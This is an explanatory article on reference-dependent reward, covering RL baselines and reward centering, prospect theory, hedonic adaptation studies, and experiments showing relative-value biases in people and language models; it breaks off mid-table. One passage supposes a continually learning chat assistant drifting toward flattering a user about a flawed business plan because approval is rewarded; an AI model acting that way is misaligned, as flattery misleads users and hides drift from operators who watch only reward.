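# Reference-dependent reward and value drift in continually learning agents

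## Rewards, reference levels and the kinds of drift

Reference-dependent reward is reward that an agent judges against a comparison level, called the *reference level*, instead of by its absolute size. A salary of $50,000 is good news to someone who expected $40,000 but bad news to someone who expected $60,000. Similarly, a learning algorithm in reinforcement learning may compare each reward with the average of recent rewards, so that an unusual reward changes the agent a lot and an ordinary one hardly changes it. If the agent keeps learning while people use it, its reference level also moves. This sometimes only rescales the signal the agent learns from, but it may sometimes change what the agent pursues. Psychologists call a related process in people hedonic adaptation, the fading of a person's emotional response to a lasting change in circumstances.

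### How a reinforcement learner updates

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical score. At each step the agent is in some *state*, the features of its situation that affect what happens next. It takes an *action* and receives a *reward*, a number it is trained to increase. A chess program might receive 1 for a winning move and 0 for every other move, and a chat assistant might receive 1 whenever a user clicks a thumbs-up. The agent's *policy*, often a neural network, gives the probability of each action in each state.

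Rewards often come long after the actions that earned them, so many agents also learn to predict them. A *value estimate* is a prediction of future reward from a state or an action. It implies nothing about what the agent cares about. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a *discount factor* γ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 three steps later counts as 0.9³, or about 0.73. The discount factor sets what *Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration* (2020) calls the agent's "patience for delayed rewards".

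Q-learning is one of the simpler algorithms of this kind. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every action a in every state s. When the agent takes the action, receives reward r and lands in a new state s′, the algorithm makes this correction:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

The bracket holds the *prediction error*, which is what the agent received and now expects, minus what it had predicted. In 1988, Richard Sutton introduced methods that learn from such errors, and textbooks and tutorials such as *From Classical to Quantum Reinforcement Learning and Its Applications in Quantum Control* (2026) call this the temporal-difference error. The learning rate α sets how much of the error goes into the estimate.

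Suppose a warehouse robot turns left at a junction, an action it currently values at 5. The turn earns a reward of 2 and brings the robot to a loading bay, where the best available action has an estimated value of 6. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, this experience implies a value of 2 + 0.9 × 6 = 7.4 for turning left. The prediction error is 2.4, and the estimate rises by a tenth of that, to 5.24. If the same thing happens again, the error is 2.16 and the estimate rises to about 5.46. After enough repetitions the error is close to zero, although the robot still turns left and receives its reward of 2 every time. The error shrinks because the estimate gets closer to 7.4, not because the robot has become less interested in the reward.

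### Reference levels and the weight of losses

A reference level is any level against which an outcome counts as a gain or a loss, such as a prediction of the reward. It may be fixed or learned, and it may be an *aspiration level*, a target not yet reached. When a learning algorithm subtracts a reference level from the reward before updating, that level is called a *baseline* and the difference is the *relative reward*.

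Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, used the simplest learned baseline, a running average that moves a small fraction β of the way towards each new reward. Subtracting it takes the same amount off whatever the agent does, so the ranking of the options survives. Their smallest example has three states in a loop, with a reward of 3 on one of the three moves and 0 on the others. At a discount factor of 0.9 the states are worth 11.07, 8.97 and 9.96. After centering they are worth 1.07, −1.03 and −0.04. The numbers look very different, but every gap between two states is the same as before. The gain is in speed: the learner no longer has to discover a large constant that plays no part in any choice. (Average-reward methods build a fuller theory on the same subtraction.)

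People appear to do something more than subtract. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 as a description of how people choose between risky options. Its value function scores outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, and it is steeper for losses than for gains. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave it a formula and fitted the numbers to the choices of 25 graduate students. With x standing for the outcome minus the reference point, the median estimates were:

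$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{0.88} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

The exponent makes each further dollar matter a little less. The 2.25 is the weight on losses, and it makes the curve's slope change abruptly at the reference point. A payment of $100 scores about 58 for someone whose reference point is $0, 0 if it is $100, and about −129 if it is $200.

Because this function has a kink, shifting the reference level changes which differences get the heavier weight, whereas with plain subtraction it would leave every comparison unchanged. Tversky and Kahneman asked subjects to compare a bet with even chances of losing $20 or winning $50 with a second bet whose bad outcome was $30 worse. The median subject found the two equally attractive when the second bet's prize was $112, or $62 more than the first prize. When the experimenters added $70 to the three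 fixed amounts, so that neither bet contained a loss, an extra $29 was enough to make up for the same $30. The experiment changed the amounts and kept the reference point at zero, but according to the theory, lowering the reference point by $70 would have had the same effect.

Estimates of the loss weight vary with the people sampled. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, collected 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955. But many of the earlier studies sampled students, whose choices are a poor guide to those of the general population. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2025), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, offered a representative sample of 1,000 Americans an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. Sixty percent accepted this bet, which loses money on average, compared with 28 percent of a student sample.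 Across their three representative surveys, about half of the participants were loss tolerant, with a loss weight below 1. A weight of 2.25 therefore should not be treated as universal. The kink at the reference point is better supported, since a loss-tolerant person's curve also bends there, but in the opposite direction.

Economists have also disputed whether people's reference point is the status quo or what they expect. Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, asked 500 laboratory subjects how many rows of blurry Greek text they would transcribe. With a 50 percent chance, the work paid 20 cents a row. Otherwise the subject got either $20 or nothing, regardless of effort. In one condition the $20 had a 45 percent chance and the zero 5 percent; in the other the odds were reversed. An extra row earns the same in both conditions,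 so a person with a fixed reference point should do the same amount of work. Subjects who weighed losses more heavily responded more strongly to the switch, as the theory of expectation-based reference points predicts. About a quarter of subjects were gain-seeking, and pooling them with the rest would have hidden much of the effect. The study also found behaviour that expectations alone do not explain. Still, it is decent evidence that in people, as in the centering algorithm, at least part of the reference level is learned.

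### Learning that continues during use

Most large language models have learned in one long stretch before release, after which their weights (the numbers that make up the network) stay fixed. *Continual learning* is learning that goes on during use. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) formally defines it as one model learning a sequence of tasks, each with its own data, while maintaining its performance on the earlier ones. The standard failure is catastrophic forgetting, a sharp drop in performance on old tasks after training on new ones.

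The most direct way for a system to keep learning is to update its weights. Chen and colleagues sort these updates by stage: further pre-training on new text, fine-tuning on new tasks, and alignment to human preferences, which may be changing. A weight update can affect every later conversation, and there is no simple way to remove one lesson and keep the others.

A system can also keep its old weights unchanged and store what it learns in memory or context, as notes or past exchanges that it reads before it answers. Chen and colleagues count added prompts and memory slots among the ways to protect old knowledge from new. If the weights have not changed, deleting the notes restores the old behaviour.

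Drift can also happen across successive releases. A developer ships one version, collects feedback on it, and trains the next version on that feedback. No single model learns during use, but the product can change a lot over several rounds.

A reference level can be overlooked in different places, depending on how the agent learns. In a system that updates its weights, it may be a variable in the training program. In a system with memory, it may be a sentence in the notes about how users usually react. Between releases, it may be the previous version, if raters judge each new answer against the old one.

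### Baseline shift, reward change and value drift

Suppose a chat assistant learns from approval clicks. An approved answer earns a reward of 1, any other answer earns 0, and the algorithm subtracts a running average of past rewards before each update. At first users approve 60 percent of answers, so the baseline is 0.6 and an approval gives a signal of 0.4. As the assistant improves, approval rises to 80 percent and the baseline rises too. If the baseline moves 1 percent of the way toward each new reward, it covers on average about 63 percent of the distance to 0.8 in 100 answers and 95 percent in 300. When it reaches 0.8, an approval gives a signal of only 0.2, and a rejection gives −0.8 instead of −0.6.

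This is a *baseline shift*: the reference level has changed, while the reward rule and the goal have stayed the same. Suppose one possible reply to a question has a 90 percent chance of approval and another has a 70 percent chance. Their average signals were 0.3 and 0.1 before the shift and are 0.1 and −0.1 after it, so the better reply still leads by 0.2. With plain subtraction, the shift does not change what the agent prefers. With a kinked valuation it might, because the weaker reply has crossed from gain to loss.

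If the operator in this example decides that an approval counts only when the answer cites a source, an approved answer without a source earns 0 instead of 1. With the baseline at 0.8, its signal drops from 0.2 to −0.8. This is a *reward change*, a change in which outcomes earn reward or in how much they earn. The new rule does not itself alter the assistant's choices; only further training can do that. A reward change can also happen without a decision by the operator. If users start to approve of curt answers that they used to reject, the same answer earns a different reward even though nobody has changed the code.

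*Value drift* is a change over time in which outcomes an agent's choices favour, with its options and information held fixed. In the following example, the old rule, which rewards approval, applies throughout. A user shows the assistant a business plan with a serious flaw. The prompt states that a frank reply will annoy the user but save his money, and that a flattering one will please him but cost him his savings. In January the assistant picks the frank reply nine times out of ten. In June, with the same prompt and replies, it picks the flattering one seven times out of ten. This is value drift even though the assistant has moved towards what the rule rewards, which an operator who watched only the reward would see as an improvement.

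### Telling the three apart

Suppose an operator has only a log of conversations, in which the share of flattering replies has doubled in six months. The same log could result from drift in the assistant, a new reward rule, more users asking for encouragement, or the assistant learning something true about which plans tend to work. A baseline shift could also produce this log, because it changes the size of each update and so the path that learning takes in the short run.

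Research on data streams has a similar problem. In *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026) distinguish *virtual drift*, where new kinds of input arrive but the right answers to the old ones still hold, from *real drift*, where the right answer to the same input changes. In one form of virtual drift, inputs become concentrated in a region that used to be rare. A model then makes more errors, even though the underlying rule has not changed, because it had learned that region only roughly. The parallel is loose, since Cossu and colleagues study changes in the world and value drift is a change in the agent. Still, comparing results on the same kinds of input is the remedy in both cases.

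To test for value drift, the operator offers the agent the same choices with the same information at two times. The prompt should state what each option leads to, as in the business-plan case, or a change in the agent's forecasts could be mistaken for a change in what it favours. To distinguish a change in the reward rule from a change in the baseline, the operator takes a stored answer and the user's reaction to it, and scores the pair under the old and current rules. If the reward differs, the rule has changed. If the reward is the same and only the signal differs, the baseline has moved. To detect a change in the users, the operator has to show the old answer to new users.

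People often answer the same question differently when asked again. Tversky and Kahneman put six of their bets to the same students in sessions several days apart, and the cash amounts that the students considered equal to each bet correlated at only 0.55 on average. That probably reflects noise rather than a change in the students' values. Longer sets of questions give more stable results. Chapman and colleagues measured 2,000 people twice, six months apart, with a series of choices that adapted to each person's earlier answers, and found attitudes to losses about as stable as their measures of risk aversion and patience. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a single pair of answers from January and June is weak evidence of drift. A fall from 90 frank replies in 100 to 88 could easily be chance, but a fall to 30 would be too large to explain that way. Unlike psychologists,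 developers can keep the January weights and run both versions side by side.

Memory makes "the same information" harder to define. If the June assistant reads back a note that users dislike criticism, the note could count as information or as part of how the assistant has changed. Running the June test with and without the notes at least locates the change. If the shift disappears when the notes are removed, it came from memory; otherwise it is in the weights.

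## Surveys of people before and after life changes

In 1971 the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell argued that people judge their lives against a reference level that shifts with their experience, so no improvement pleases them for long. They called this the hedonic treadmill. *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* (Luhmann and Intelisano, 2018) traces the idea to research on perception. In the 1940s Harry Helson had proposed that a weight feels heavy or light compared with an average of the weights a person has lifted before, and that each new weight shifts the average. Brickman and Campbell applied this to pleasure, and added that people also compare themselves with others and compare one part of their own life with other parts. They drew some odd conclusions, including that "the happiest adult is one who had a moderately unhappy childhood".

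In 1999 Shane Frederick and George Loewenstein wrote the idea down in a form very close to the running-average baseline of reward centering. With X for how good a person's circumstances are, A for the reference level and u for the emotional response, their equations are:

$$A_t = a\,X_{t-1} + (1-a)\,A_{t-1}, \qquad u_t = c + f(X_t - A_t)$$

The level moves at rate *a*, and *f* is an S-shaped curve like the one in prospect theory. The constant *c* allows for things that feel good or bad regardless of what came before, such as starting a new romance.

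Suppose f is the plain difference and c is 0. Someone's circumstances improve from 5 to 8 and stay there, and the level closes 30 percent of the remaining gap each year. The response is 3 at first, 2.1 after one year and 0.5 after five. If circumstances then fall back to 5, the response is −2.5, although the person is no worse off than at the start. Frederick and Loewenstein also described desensitisation, in which the level does not change but the curve f becomes flatter. The response fades in that case too, but a return to 5 produces no negative response.

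Set-point theory, by contrast, holds that each person's well-being returns to a personal level that is largely inherited. This level, the set point, is not a standard for judging circumstances. David Lykken and Auke Tellegen, who introduced the term in 1996, estimated from twin data that the stable part of well-being is 80 percent heritable, and they suggested that trying to be happier may be "as futile as trying to be taller". But a later meta-analysis that Luhmann and Intelisano cite attributes only 52 percent of the variation in life satisfaction to stable influences, so events could explain much of the rest.

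### The 1978 comparison

The best-known evidence for the treadmill is a 1978 study by Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman, who interviewed 22 winners of the Illinois State Lottery, 29 people paralyzed in accidents, and 22 controls. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average, the controls at 3.82 and the accident victims at 2.96. The winners also reported less enjoyment of ordinary things such as eating breakfast or talking with a friend, as one would expect if their reference level had risen.

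The accident victims were clearly less happy than the controls, by a large gap of 0.75 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the answers are spread). Their average was still above the middle of the scale, which is better than people might have guessed. The gap between the groups was lost in the retelling. According to Replication Index's *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (2026), a textbook chapter, Ed Diener wrote in his influential 1984 review, "Lottery winners are no happier, and quadriplegics no less happy, than normal controls."

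Even equal averages would not have shown adaptation, because adaptation is a change within a person and the 1978 study had no measurements from before the event. An accident victim who scores 3 today may have dropped from 4 to 3 and stayed there, or dropped from 5 to 1 and then recovered halfway. Lucas, Clark and colleagues (2003), in *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness*, point out that people with spinal injuries may have been young, active athletes with above-average well-being. If so, they lost more than a comparison with average people suggests. A single survey would instead overstate the effect of marriage on happiness, because happier people are more likely to marry in the first place.

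### Following the same people

Panel studies interview the same people year after year, and some of them marry, lose a job or fall ill during the study. Since 1984, the German Socio-Economic Panel has asked its participants to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10.

Lucas and colleagues used 15 years of this panel, with more than 24,000 people, to study marriage and widowhood. On average, people reacted to the event and then moved back toward their earlier level. Lucas later reviewed the German data together with a British panel. *Life's Ups and Downs May Stick*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of that review, reports that the peak around a wedding is gone within a couple of years, while adapting to widowhood takes about seven years on average.

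But individuals differed widely from these averages. People who reacted strongly at first were still far from their baseline years later, and many people moved in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts. If half of all newlyweds settle one point above where they began and the other half one point below, the average will show perfect adaptation even though nobody has adapted.

The choice of baseline also affects whether people appear to adapt. Yap, Anusic and Lucas (2012) repeated the marriage analysis with a matched group of people who stayed single. The married people returned to their earlier level of life satisfaction, but the single people fell below theirs over the same years. Marriage therefore probably left people permanently more satisfied than they would otherwise have been. When scores are falling anyway, a return to the old score is weak evidence of adaptation.

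Job loss seems to have a more lasting effect than marriage. In *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction* (2004), Lucas and colleagues found that people's life satisfaction fell sharply when they became unemployed and then partly recovered, but on average did not return to its earlier level, even after they found work. People who had been unemployed before reacted just as badly to a new spell as people who had not, which is hard to reconcile with any theory in which experience lowers the standard people judge their lives by.

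It is less certain whether unemployment leaves a scar, meaning lower satisfaction that persists after re-employment. Replication Index reports that the scar did not replicate in studies with better controls, and that most of the effect of unemployment comes from lost income. On this account, satisfaction stays low while people are out of work and recovers when they find a job. The chapter also reports no honeymoon, or temporary boost in satisfaction, when people start new jobs. If the reference level had fallen during unemployment, the same arithmetic that gave −2.5 in the example above would predict a positive rebound, because an ordinary job would feel better than it did before.

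The largest measured drops in life satisfaction follow disability. In a 2007 study, Lucas tracked 679 Germans for about seven years on each side of the onset of a long-term disability, and 272 Britons for somewhat shorter periods. Satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, with little recovery. But Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee (2008) applied a different statistical model to one of the same panels and found considerable adaptation. According to Replication Index, many of the participants were older people whose disability was one step in a longer decline. Data from people whose health keeps getting worse are weak evidence about adaptation to a stable condition.

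Kathleen Bogart's 2014 study compared people who were born with a mobility disability with people who acquired one later. The first group was more satisfied, and having the disability from birth predicted satisfaction, while the number of years a person had lived with it did not. Replication Index suggests that people born with a disability form their idea of a good life around it, while people who acquire one later have to revise an idea they already hold, and may never finish. If so, some reference levels move very slowly or never fully adjust. But Bogart compared different people at one time, so her result shares the main weakness of the 1978 study.

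Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues (2012), in *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events*, combined longitudinal data from 188 publications, covering 65,911 people, four family events and four work events. For most events, they found stronger and more consistent effects on people's judgements of their lives than on their emotions. After childbirth, the two moved in different directions. Whether an event is supposed to be desirable did not explain how people responded to it. Luhmann and Intelisano, reviewing this meta-analysis with the panel studies, conclude that people on average adapt within a few years to marriage, childbirth and divorce, and more slowly to bereavement, while the effects of unemployment and disability tend to last. Researchers survey most panels once a year, so they can easily miss changes in the first months after an event, when well-being varies most.

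### Lottery wins as a natural experiment

Unlike marriage or job loss, a lottery win does not depend on a person's character or circumstances, provided one compares people with the same chance of winning. For *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini surveyed 3,362 Swedish players 5 to 22 years after a draw. In one lottery, they matched each large winner with non-winners of the same sex and birth year who held the same number of tickets. For the scratch-card prizes, they compared players who had won different amounts under the same rules. The invitation letter did not mention lotteries, and they published their analysis plan before they received any answers.

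A prize of $100,000 after tax raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations. That is about 0.07 points on the 0-to-10 scale, so a prize of $400,000 would add a little under 0.3 points if the effect is proportional to the size of the prize. Satisfaction with personal finances rose by 0.067 standard deviations per $100,000. The estimates for happiness and mental health were 0.016 and 0.013, and neither differed significantly from zero.

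The gain in life satisfaction did not fade. The estimate was 0.058 among players who answered at least 11 years after winning, although their satisfaction with their finances seemed to weaken as years passed. The winners still had much of the money, so they were responding to circumstances that really were better. The year in which people won was not random, so the trend over time is less certain than the overall effect. Nobody answered within the first five years, so an early burst of satisfaction may have already worn off, but the study does rule out complete adaptation.

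Lindqvist and colleagues also rescaled the 1978 result. The winners in that study had received $1.18 million on average in 2011 prices. For each $100,000, they were happier than the controls by 0.014 standard deviations, almost the same as the Swedish figure of 0.016. With only 22 winners, even a total gain of half a standard deviation would not have been statistically significant, so the 1978 result is compatible with no lasting effect but also with a fairly large one.

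The Swedish data cannot show whether people judge their wealth against their own past or against their neighbours' wealth, because a prize makes the winner richer relative to both. Every prize is also a gain, so the study cannot show whether people adapt more slowly to losses, as the heavier weight on losses in prospect theory might suggest.

### The same feeling or a different scale

All of these results depend on people's ratings of themselves. Suppose a woman rates her life at 7 before an accident that leaves her unable to walk, at 4 just afterwards and at 7 again three years later. She may feel as good as she used to, or she may now use the scale differently, so that 7 means a good life for someone who cannot walk. Researchers call the second possibility *scale recalibration*. It matters a great deal to health economists, who want to know whether a higher rating means that a patient's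 life has improved.

One proposed check is the *then-test*, in which people rate their earlier life again from their present point of view. If the woman now gives her life before the accident a 9, the two-point difference from her original answer is an estimate of how far her scale has moved. But nostalgia can also change how people remember and rate the past, and the then-test can't separate that effect from a changed scale. In the 1978 study, accident victims rated their past happiness at 4.41, against 3.32 for the controls, and Brickman and his colleagues attributed this to nostalgia.

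Anchoring vignettes, which Gary King and colleagues developed for comparing survey answers across countries, don't rely on respondents' memory. Before and after the accident, the woman rates the life of the same fictional person, say a teacher with chronic back pain and two close friends. If her rating of the teacher's life rises from 5 to 7, she is probably using the scale differently. But the accident may also have changed her opinion of how much pain matters in a life, in which case the higher rating reflects a sincere change of judgement.

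In 2005, Frans Oort proposed a statistical test based on how the answers to several related questions fit together. If people start to answer one question more favourably than their other answers would predict, they have probably recalibrated the scale they use for that question. If their answers to it become more closely related to their other answers, its importance to them may have changed. The test misses a shift that affects every question equally.

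Sebastian Galiani and colleagues studied extremely poor families in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay, some of whom were randomly assigned to receive prefabricated houses. Recipients' satisfaction with their housing rose and stayed up. Their satisfaction with quality of life also rose, but that gain had vanished within about 28 months. This is a rough check on whether the families had become stricter with every scale, because their housing ratings should then have fallen too. Replication Index suggests that people asked about life as a whole think of their relationships, work and health, and stop thinking about a house once it is familiar. If so, the gain faded because their attention shifted, and they may have valued the house as much as ever.

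Recalibration is a better explanation for effects that fade than for effects that last, so the dispute over it casts least doubt on the lasting effects. If the Swedish winners had become stricter judges of their lives, their true gain would be larger than 0.037. Similarly, people with disabilities would have a larger true loss than their answers suggest if they had become more lenient.

### Satisfaction and choice

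The surveys are consistent with a reference level that moves part of the way after some events and hardly at all after others. Marriage probably gives the strongest evidence that the level moves, and unemployment the weakest. Even where satisfaction fades, desensitisation, changes in attention or recalibration could also explain it, and annual life-satisfaction scores seldom separate these explanations from a moving reference level.

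None of these explanations requires a change in what people pursue. Value drift shows up in people's choices, which satisfaction questions don't measure. A lottery winner whose delight has worn off may still always prefer being rich to being poor, much as the warehouse robot kept turning left after its prediction error had faded.

People's behavior after an event also doesn't establish whether their goals changed. The Swedish winners worked slightly less and put a substantial share of their winnings into financial assets. But the money gave them different options, and a person whose goals had never changed might well do the same.

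Disability comes closest to a change in goals, if people do revise their ideals. Researchers could test this by asking people about the same trade-off before and after they become disabled, such as how many years of life they would give up for full mobility. Even then, the answers might change because people had learned what living with a disability is like, rather than because their goals had changed. These explanations are easier to separate in laboratory studies of relative valuation, because the experimenter can fix both the options and what people know about them.

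## Choice experiments on people and language models

Laboratory studies of relative valuation usually have two phases. In the learning phase, the participant chooses many times between the options in fixed pairs and sees the resulting rewards. In the transfer test, the experimenter mixes up the pairs and stops showing the rewards. The participant has to rely on what they learned in the first phase to compare options that have never appeared together.

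In Hayes, Yax and Palminteri's *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), slot machines A and B form a poor pair, paying about $15 and $18, and C and D form a richer pair, paying about $21 and $24. Participants soon learn to choose B over A and D over C. The transfer test then offers B against C, and anyone who has learned what the machines pay should choose C, which is worth $3 more. But a learner that judges each payoff against the average of its own pair ($16.50 for the poor pair and $22.50 for the richer one) values B at +1.50 and C at −1.50, so it picks B and earns about $3 less each time.

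The subtraction did not change the differences within each pair, since B is still $3 ahead of A and D is still $3 ahead of C. Reward centering is harmless for the same reason, because it subtracts one running average from every reward. The learner in this example subtracts a different amount in each pair, so its values are misleading when it compares options with different baselines.

### Relative value in people

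Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, ran such a task with 60 people and four kinds of pairs of options. In two kinds, people could win either €1 or 10 cents, and in the other two they could lose the same amounts. The better option in a winning pair paid out 75 percent of the time and the worse one 25 percent. In a losing pair, the better option lost money only 25 percent of the time.

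The better 10-cent option was therefore worth an average of 7.5 cents a turn, and the worse €1 option 25 cents. In the transfer test, people chose the better 10-cent option in 71 percent of the choices where it appeared, but the worse €1 option in only 41 percent. They also favoured the better 10-cent losing option, which lost them an average of 2.5 cents a turn, over the worse 10-cent winning option, which earned them 2.5 cents. Both reversals also appeared when people chose directly between the two options.

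The same way of valuing outcomes seems to help during the learning phase. A learner that records absolute amounts would get a much weaker signal from a 10-cent prize than from a €1 prize, so it should do much worse in the small-stakes pairs. People did only a little worse there, and they learned to avoid losses as well as they learned to seek gains. In its account of a 2021 follow-up study, LNC2, the Paris laboratory where Stefano Palminteri works, says that recording outcomes simply as wins or losses makes decisions faster and better, which makes up for occasional errors when options turn up in a new setting.

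Bavard and colleagues compared several learning rules with the choices people made. The best was a mixture, in which each outcome counts as

$$R = \omega R_{\text{rel}} + (1-\omega) R_{\text{abs}}$$

Here R_rel is the outcome on a scale set by its own pair, R_abs is the actual amount, and ω is the weight on the relative part. The mixture also did better than a rule that stores absolute values and rescales them only at the moment of choice. This suggests that people distort an outcome as they take it in, so the value they remember is already distorted. The effect grew during learning and was stronger in people who better understood the task's structure, so carelessness is unlikely to explain it.

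Subtracting an average is one way to put outcomes on a relative scale. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* (Bavard and Palminteri, 2023) discusses another, range normalization, which uses the lowest and highest values in a context as the ends of the scale. This removes differences in stakes as well as in level. The better 10-cent option and the better €1 option would get the same value, whereas subtraction alone would give the €1 option a much higher value.

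The effect does not seem to depend much on culture. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, summarizes a study in which Palminteri's team found very similar range adaptation in eleven countries, although risk aversion differed a lot between them. The effect may not be specific to humans either. Bordeaux Neurocampus' *Humans and Rats* describes a 2026 experiment in which Lachlan Ferguson, Shauna Parkes and colleagues gave people and rats closely matched tasks, with money for the people and food for the rats. Both species preferred the better option of a poor pair to the worse option of a rich pair, even when the option from the rich pair paid off more often. The model that best fitted both species compares each outcome with the average reward in its context, as in the slot machine example.

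### Habit and the pleasure of winning

Habit, as well as a moving reference level, could cause these errors. People repeatedly choose the better option of a pair during learning, so they may favour it later because they are used to choosing it. Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025), in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, tested this with nine new tasks, taken by 351 people, and six older datasets.

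In some of their tasks, one pair of options had reward probabilities of 70 and 50 percent and the other had 70 and 20 percent. The two best options were equally good, but on the first transfer trial 73 percent of participants chose the one from the 70/20 pair. Relative value predicts this, because that option was better than its partner by a larger margin. Habit also predicts it, because people find the better option more easily when its partner is bad, and so choose it more often during learning.

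To separate the two, Wagner and colleagues showed a 70/50 pair 50 times and a 70/40 pair only 30 times. The best option of the 70/40 pair still had the larger advantage over its partner, but now only 29 percent preferred it. A model that combined ordinary reward learning with a tendency to repeat past choices fitted the data better than every relative-valuation model they tried. Their older datasets included the one from Bavard and colleagues. This is a serious challenge to the standard account, and it is most convincing for options of equal value, where a mild habit is enough to decide the choice.

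Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, proposed that people give themselves an internal reward for picking the best available option, in addition to the money. In one dataset of 75 people, the share of correct choices fell to 40 percent when people chose between the better option from a losing pair and the worse option from a winning pair. The internal-reward model and range adaptation both described these choices adequately, so the choices alone don't show which is right.

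The three accounts differ on what the learner wants. In the account with a reference level for each pair, the learner wants money but misjudges which option pays more. In Molinaro and Collins's account, the learner also wants to win, so choosing B over C might not be a complete mistake. If habit explains the errors, they are weak evidence of what the learner wants.

### Momentary happiness

Reference levels also appear in how people feel from one minute to the next. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, had 26 people in a brain scanner choose repeatedly between a certain amount of money and a gamble. After every two or three choices, the participants used a slider to answer the question "How happy are you right now?" The model that best explained the answers was

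$$H_t = w_0 + w_1\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}CR_j + w_2\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}EV_j + w_3\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}RPE_j$$

CR is a guaranteed reward the person accepted, EV is the average payoff of a gamble the person took, and RPE is the prediction error, or the gamble's actual payoff minus EV. The forgetting factor γ makes older events count for less and is unrelated to the discount factor.

For a single gamble with payoff R, the last two terms add up to w₃R − (w₃ − w₂)EV. The estimate of w₃ was larger than the estimate of w₂, so the same win makes people less happy if they expected more. Suppose w₂ is 4 and w₃ is 6. Winning £2 then adds 10 points of happiness for someone who expected £1 on average, but 9 points for someone who expected £1.50. As in the choice experiments, the payoff itself matters as well as how it compares with a reference level.

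The participants' money grew from £20 to £28.51 on average, but their happiness went from 60 to 54 on a scale of 100, a change that could easily be chance. The average forgetting factor was 0.61, so a pound won five trials ago had about 8 percent of the effect of a pound won just now. Rutledge and colleagues could predict the final rating from the last ten trials, and total earnings added nothing to the prediction. Showing people their current earnings on screen made little difference to the model's fit.

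A smartphone version with 18,420 players showed the same pattern. FORRT's atlas of replication studies lists a preregistered replication by Vanhasbroeck and colleagues (2021) that mostly confirmed the original results. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge had 75 people learn by trial and error which of two cars was more likely to win, and reached the conclusion in the title.

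Rutledge and colleagues connect their model to the hedonic treadmill, but their experiment did not test that link because its gambles had known odds that did not improve. The flat happiness in their data comes largely from quick forgetting.

### Language models in the transfer test

A language model can do the two-phase task in text. Each prompt contains the payoffs so far and a request for the next choice. Any improvement comes from reading the list of payoffs, which researchers call *in-context learning*. The list stays in the prompt during the transfer test, so the model only has to average the payoffs from B and C, while a person has to remember them.

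Hayes and colleagues first tried this in December 2023 and January 2024, with eight slot machines, presented in pairs, that paid from $15 to $36 on average. Two of their four models, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2-70B, learned the pairs well enough for a transfer test. GPT-4 Turbo chose the better machine of each pair almost 99 percent of the time by the fifth attempt. But in the transfer test it tended to choose a machine that had been the better of its pair over one that paid $3 more but had been the worse of its pair. Llama-2-70B showed at most a weak bias of this kind.

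The bias grew in both models when they changed the prompt so that each line of the list stated how many dollars more or less one machine had paid than the other. Llama-2-70B chose a $33 machine over an $18 one in only 6 of 30 runs. When they instead put every payoff on its own line, which hid the pairs, the bias nearly disappeared in GPT-4 Turbo but not in Llama-2-70B.

Asking the models to rate their feelings about the two machines before choosing made little difference, and the ratings followed relative value. Asking them to estimate the payoffs first removed the bias in both models, whereas the same request had only reduced it in people.

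Habit is a poor explanation for these models' choices, whatever Wagner and colleagues have shown about people. The prompts listed what both machines had paid but not which one the model had chosen, so the model had no past choices to repeat.

The larger study is Hayes, Yax and Palminteri's *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024), later published in a journal as *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* (2025). It tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, a preview version of GPT-4, Llama-2-70B and Mixtral-8x7B on five tasks adapted from experiments on people. Each model did every task with two kinds of prompt, one that listed the payoffs neutrally and one that added explicit comparisons between them. There were 30 runs of each combination of model, task and prompt, or 1,200 in total.

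Telling the model which option won raised its accuracy in the learning phase from 0.746 to 0.815, but lowered it in the transfer test from 0.771 to 0.734. The model saw the same payoffs with and without these comparisons. The comparisons make the pairs easier to learn, but they also make the model's choices depend less on the payoff amounts, which it needs when the options no longer appear in their original pairs.

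Hayes and colleagues measured the bias itself by counting how often the models chose the option that had usually beaten its partners in the learning phase. Even a perfect chooser often picks such options, because they are often the best ones, so its rate is the right baseline. In the table, an asterisk marks a rate significantly above this baseline.

| Task | Perfect chooser | Neutral prompt | Prompt with comparisons |
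|---|---|---|---|
| Wins and losses of €1 or €0.10, four pairs | 62.5% | 64.3% | 77.6%* |
| One point or nothing, two pairs | 75.0% | 73.8% | 78.7%* |
| Average payoffs from $15 to $36, four pairs | 62.5% | 72.1%* | 92.6%* |
| Average payoffs from $14 to $86, two pairs and two triplets | 96.9% | 81.1% | 93.6% |
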